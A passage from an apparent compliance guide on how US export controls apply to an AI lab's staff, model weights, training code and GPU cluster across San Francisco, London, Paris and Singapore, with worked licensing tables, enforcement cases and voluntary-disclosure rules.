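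Time blocking works for a machine on a bench but not for a code repository, which people can access at any hour. For software, the equivalent is a separate repository with its own access list, and servers from which nobody can copy the weights. The lab's internal search engine and AI assistants must follow the same access lists.

Logs should record who opened a file as well as who downloaded it, because reading source code on a screen is a release even if nobody downloads it. These logs also help the lab establish later what somebody saw, which is hard to reconstruct from a list of who had access.

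Tennessee Tech's *Export Control Technology Control Plan Template* requires researchers to state how they will deal with staff who leave or start a new project. Project changes are easier to miss. When an employee resigns, someone usually closes the account, but an engineer who changes teams often keeps the old permissions and gains new ones.

### Travel and review

One university's *Screening Procedures Matrix* (2026) requires details of the equipment a traveller plans to take, including phones and laptops. For destinations on its list of countries of concern, the university also screens the people and organisations the traveller will visit. An AI lab can adopt this procedure and add a default rule that travellers take a clean laptop and can't access listed technology or closed weights from abroad unless compliance staff have approved it.

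The plan needs a review date, but the lab should review it sooner after events such as a new model, a change of project or employer, a new export rule, or a long posting abroad. Postings are easy to forget. British permanent residence generally lapses after two continuous years outside the country, and an American green card holder who lives abroad for more than a year can lose that status. A transfer to Singapore could therefore change which country counts for export controls, even if the researcher's citizenship stays the same.

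### Five researchers at four sites

Suppose a lab is comparing San Francisco, London, Paris and Singapore for the same five researchers and the same four tasks. The example rests on these assumptions:

- The closed model is American, its weights are EAR99, and the developer has lawfully lent the lab a copy.
- Each site has written its own training code with help from an American AI model that runs on US servers. The code includes no encryption functions or chip-design tools.
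- The cluster has 1,000 H100s, which the lab obtained lawfully. In Singapore, a locally founded lab needed a US licence to get them.
- The San Francisco lab is an American company, and each of the others is a local one.
- The fifth researcher is a Chinese citizen. A Chinese university on the Entity List still pays her salary and expects to use her results. Its entry requires a licence for everything subject to the EAR.
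- Nobody is working on weapons or for military intelligence.

In the table, each answer applies at all four sites unless the cell says otherwise.

| Researcher | Use the model by API | Hold its weights | Edit training code | Run the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Free: remote use is not an export | Free: EAR99, and not a foreign person | Free: not a foreign person | Free: use reveals no chip technology |
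| Indian citizen on a US work visa | Free: remote use is not an export | Free: EAR99 | Free: EAR99 at most | Free: use reveals no chip technology |
| Chinese citizen with British permanent residence | Free: remote use is not an export | Free: EAR99 | Free: EAR99 at most | Free: the chip rules depend on headquarters, not nationality |
| Iranian citizen with a US green card | Free: remote use is not an export | Free: EAR99, and not a foreign person | Free: not a foreign person | Free: use reveals no chip technology |
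| Researcher seconded by a listed Chinese university | Free: remote use is not an export | Licence needed: Entity List | San Francisco: licence needed (Entity List). Other sites: unclear (origin of the code) | San Francisco: free (the data-centre rule covers chips abroad). Other sites: unclear (data-centre rule) |

The table covers 80 combinations of person, task and site. Of these, 69 are free, 5 need a licence and 6 are unclear. All 11 that are not free belong to the secondee, because of who employs her. If she left the university and the lab hired her directly, all her combinations would be free, even though she would still be a Chinese citizen. It would not change much if she resigned only on paper and promised to return to the university with the results.

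**The weights** are an EAR99 item, so nationality matters little. Giving the Indian researcher access is a deemed export in San Francisco and a deemed reexport in the other three cities, and neither needs a licence. In London, giving access to the Chinese citizen with British residence is not a deemed reexport, because US rules treat her as belonging to the UK. The secondee needs a licence at every site because American weights stay subject to the EAR abroad.

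**Work on the training code** is the only task for which moving abroad might remove a licence requirement. The secondee needs a licence to see the code in San Francisco, but would not need one in London, Paris or Singapore if the code were wholly local. The American coding model makes this uncertain, because BIS has not settled the origin of code that such a model writes. Until BIS does, the lab should keep the code from her or apply for a licence.

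**The cluster** of 1,000 chips has a TPP of 15,832,000 (1,000 × 15,832), above the 12,000,000 limit for data centres abroad. The lab needs a licence if the secondee runs all of it for her university rather than for the lab. A fixed cap of 700 chips, or 11,082,400 TPP, keeps her below the limit in either case, provided that no other Chinese organisation uses the cluster. At every site she should work only from published manuals, because the Entity List requirement can also cover unpublished operating notes.

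Wherever they work, the US citizen and the Iranian green card holder are also subject to the US rules on helping weapons programmes and military intelligence.

### Permission to join the site

The table leaves out the host country's checks on people. In London, the Indian citizen, the Iranian citizen and the secondee would probably need ATAS certificates before applying for visas to do AI research. An American green card does not exempt its holder. The US citizen is exempt, and so is the Chinese citizen, because she is a permanent resident of Britain. The Iranian researcher, who is one of the easiest people to clear in San Francisco, is therefore possibly one of the slowest to clear in London.

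If the Paris lab is a restricted zone, all five researchers, including the American, need the ministry's favourable opinion. Otherwise, none of them does. Singapore has no such check, though each of them would need permission to work there.

The result for one person can also reverse when the item changes. If the lab received American notes on gate-all-around chips, the Chinese citizen's British residence would exempt her from the licence requirement in San Francisco. A Chinese colleague with only a British work visa could need a licence.

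### The same researchers under an order like that of June 2026

Now suppose the Commerce Department sends the American developer a letter like the one Anthropic received, covering the model in the example. The order names the model, so it leaves the training code and the cluster alone. It changes the other two tasks as follows:

| Researcher | API in San Francisco | API at other sites | Weights in San Francisco | Weights at other sites |
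|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Free | Unclear | Free | Unclear |
| Indian citizen on a US work visa | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Chinese citizen with British permanent residence | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Iranian citizen with a US green card | Free | Unclear | Free | Unclear |
| Researcher seconded by a listed Chinese university | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |

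The number of combinations that need no licence drops from 69 to 37. Of the rest, 25 need a licence and 18 are unclear. Nationality made no difference in the ordinary table, but it now determines almost every result. British residence no longer helps the Chinese researcher, because Britons need a licence too.

The answers for the two people with American status abroad are unclear because of their employer. An American in London is not a foreign person, but a lab organised under British law is, and she would be using the lab's account. The June letter also covered exports to any destination, so sending a new copy of the weights to London would need a licence. It is less clear whether she could keep using a copy already there.

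Even the free answers will be of little use if the developer switches the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did. A lab can prepare by giving each closed model its own access group, which an administrator can close in minutes. It can also keep a current list of staff who are US persons, so that it can show who qualifies if the developer later readmits them.

### How plans fail

Penalties for releasing technology to a company's own staff are rarer than penalties for shipments. The cases that exist tend to involve ordinary lapses.

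In 2014 **Intevac**, a Californian equipment maker, paid $115,000 to settle BIS's allegations about a Russian employee in Santa Clara. BIS said the company had let the employee see drawings and production technology in ECCN 3E001 without a licence, and that the access continued after the company knew it needed one. Because a licence application can be used as evidence of when an employer understood the problem, the employer should remove the employee's access before applying.

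John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, went to prison after giving Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to technical data from an Air Force drone project. A court sentenced him to four years in 2009. An American student was supposed to handle the controlled data and a Chinese student the rest, but this division broke down as the work went on. Roth also took project material to China. The university's export control officer had warned him about the rules when he wanted to involve the Iranian student.

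In 2024 Boeing agreed to pay $51 million to settle State Department charges that included releasing controlled data to foreign employees. Three employees in China had downloaded military data from a company library 25 times between 2013 and 2017. Boeing disclosed the violations voluntarily, and the department let it spend $24 million of the penalty on improving compliance. The library's permissions failed to prevent the downloads, and such permissions matter more to an AI lab than physical access controls.

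Roth and Boeing broke the State Department's rules on military technology. A lab with ordinary training code faces a much smaller risk, but in all three cases access continued after someone should have stopped it.

Recent BIS cases about shipments show errors in other parts of a plan. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes several:

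- **Classification.** Compliance staff at Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, used a test from import law to decide that machines assembled in South Korea were foreign-made. The company agreed to pay about $252 million.
- **Employer checks.** Cadence, a chip-design software company, sold to a customer that was an alias of a listed Chinese military university. BIS said it had reason to know. Cadence's combined penalties and forfeitures came to $140 million.
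- **Rule changes.** Bosch's small export control team did not have the expertise or resources to deal with a new direct product rule in 2020. German subsidiaries then supplied Huawei without the necessary US licences, and BIS imposed a penalty of about $36 million.

The Cadence case is most relevant to the secondee. A search for her employer's exact name would miss an alias, so the lab should also search for the employer's address, website and parent organisation. Cadence still exported to an organisation associated with its customer after Cadence's lawyers had found warning signs and worked to drop that customer. A plan must therefore ensure that a warning reaches whoever controls the accounts.

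### Maximum penalties and voluntary disclosure

Each wilful violation of the EAR carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent. The maximum for each violation is $374,474 (as adjusted for inflation in January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Applied Materials paid twice the transaction value. BIS can also take away a company's right to export or to receive American items, which could do more damage to a lab than a fine.

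The value of a conversation is hard to measure, and BIS lets applicants for deemed export licences enter a nominal value of $1. The fixed sum may therefore be the more relevant limit in a case about staff access. The total can still exceed that sum, because BIS may charge several releases as separate violations.

Under section 764.5 of the EAR, a company that voluntarily reports a violation notifies BIS soon after discovering it and normally has 180 days to send a full account. For a less serious violation, BIS's penalty guidelines set the starting point at up to half the transaction's value if the company disclosed it, and up to the full value if it did not. For a serious violation, the starting point is the statutory maximum, or half that if the company disclosed it. BIS treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor.

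Prosecutors apply their own policy, so disclosure to BIS does not rule out prosecution. The Justice Department declined to prosecute Bosch, citing the company's disclosure, cooperation and repairs to its compliance system, but Bosch still paid the civil penalty.

A lab that finds an improper release should close the access, save the logs and ask a lawyer whether to report it, all before starting a long internal discussion by email. Reporting is usually the better choice if the release involved listed technology and several people know about it. BIS's enforcement budget rose by $44 million in fiscal year 2026. According to Miller & Chevalier, the bureau has asked for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double the size of the enforcement team.

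### Open models, local models and split sites

**Using only open models** reduces exposure the most. If the lab in the example replaced the closed American model with published weights that it had already downloaded, everyone, including the secondee, could use and hold them. The number of free combinations would rise from 69 to 73, and an order against the American developer would not reduce that number. The lab could also invite partners from China without negotiating access to a developer's weights.

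This arrangement hinders research into particular closed models, because open models may not have the same safeguards or weaknesses. Privately fine-tuning an open model also creates new, unpublished weights. In San Francisco those weights are subject to the EAR, so the secondee would need a licence for them even though she could download the original model at home.

**Training models at the host site** gives the lab weights whose internals it can study and that no American supplier can withdraw. Weights trained in London, Paris or Singapore would normally be outside the EAR if they contained no American material, so the secondee could hold them there. The lab would first have to check whether her university is subject to one of the direct product rules for listed organisations. The host country's end-use controls and China's rules on what she brings with her would still apply.

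Computing power limits this approach. At 40% of their theoretical speed, the 1,000 H100s would take about eight years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. The lab could train good models for experiments, but experiments on them would give only indirect evidence about the strongest commercial models. The lab would also still depend on American chips.

**Splitting the sites** means keeping closed American weights and listed chip technology in San Francisco and doing open or locally trained work elsewhere. This limits the harm from a mistake, because a wrong permission in London can't expose files that were never stored there. It also leaves the lab with staff in the United States who could keep working under an order like the one in June, if the developer could check their nationality.

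Dividing research between two sites works less well in practice than on an organisation chart. Researchers at the two sites will want to share results, code and screens, and sharing unpublished material from San Francisco is an export each time. If an administrator in one city controls access in the other, that alone can make an upload a transfer abroad under British rules. The lab also pays for two security teams and two clusters. Managers who assign people to sites by passport risk discrimination claims, which they could mostly avoid by assigning people by project.

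The example gives a lab that works only on models little reason to pay for separate sites. Ordinarily, its only licensing problem concerns one secondee, who could work on open models instead. A sudden order could cut off its supplies, but a downloaded open model would partly solve that problem. The case for separate sites is much stronger for a lab with a chip-design team or several partners on the Entity List.
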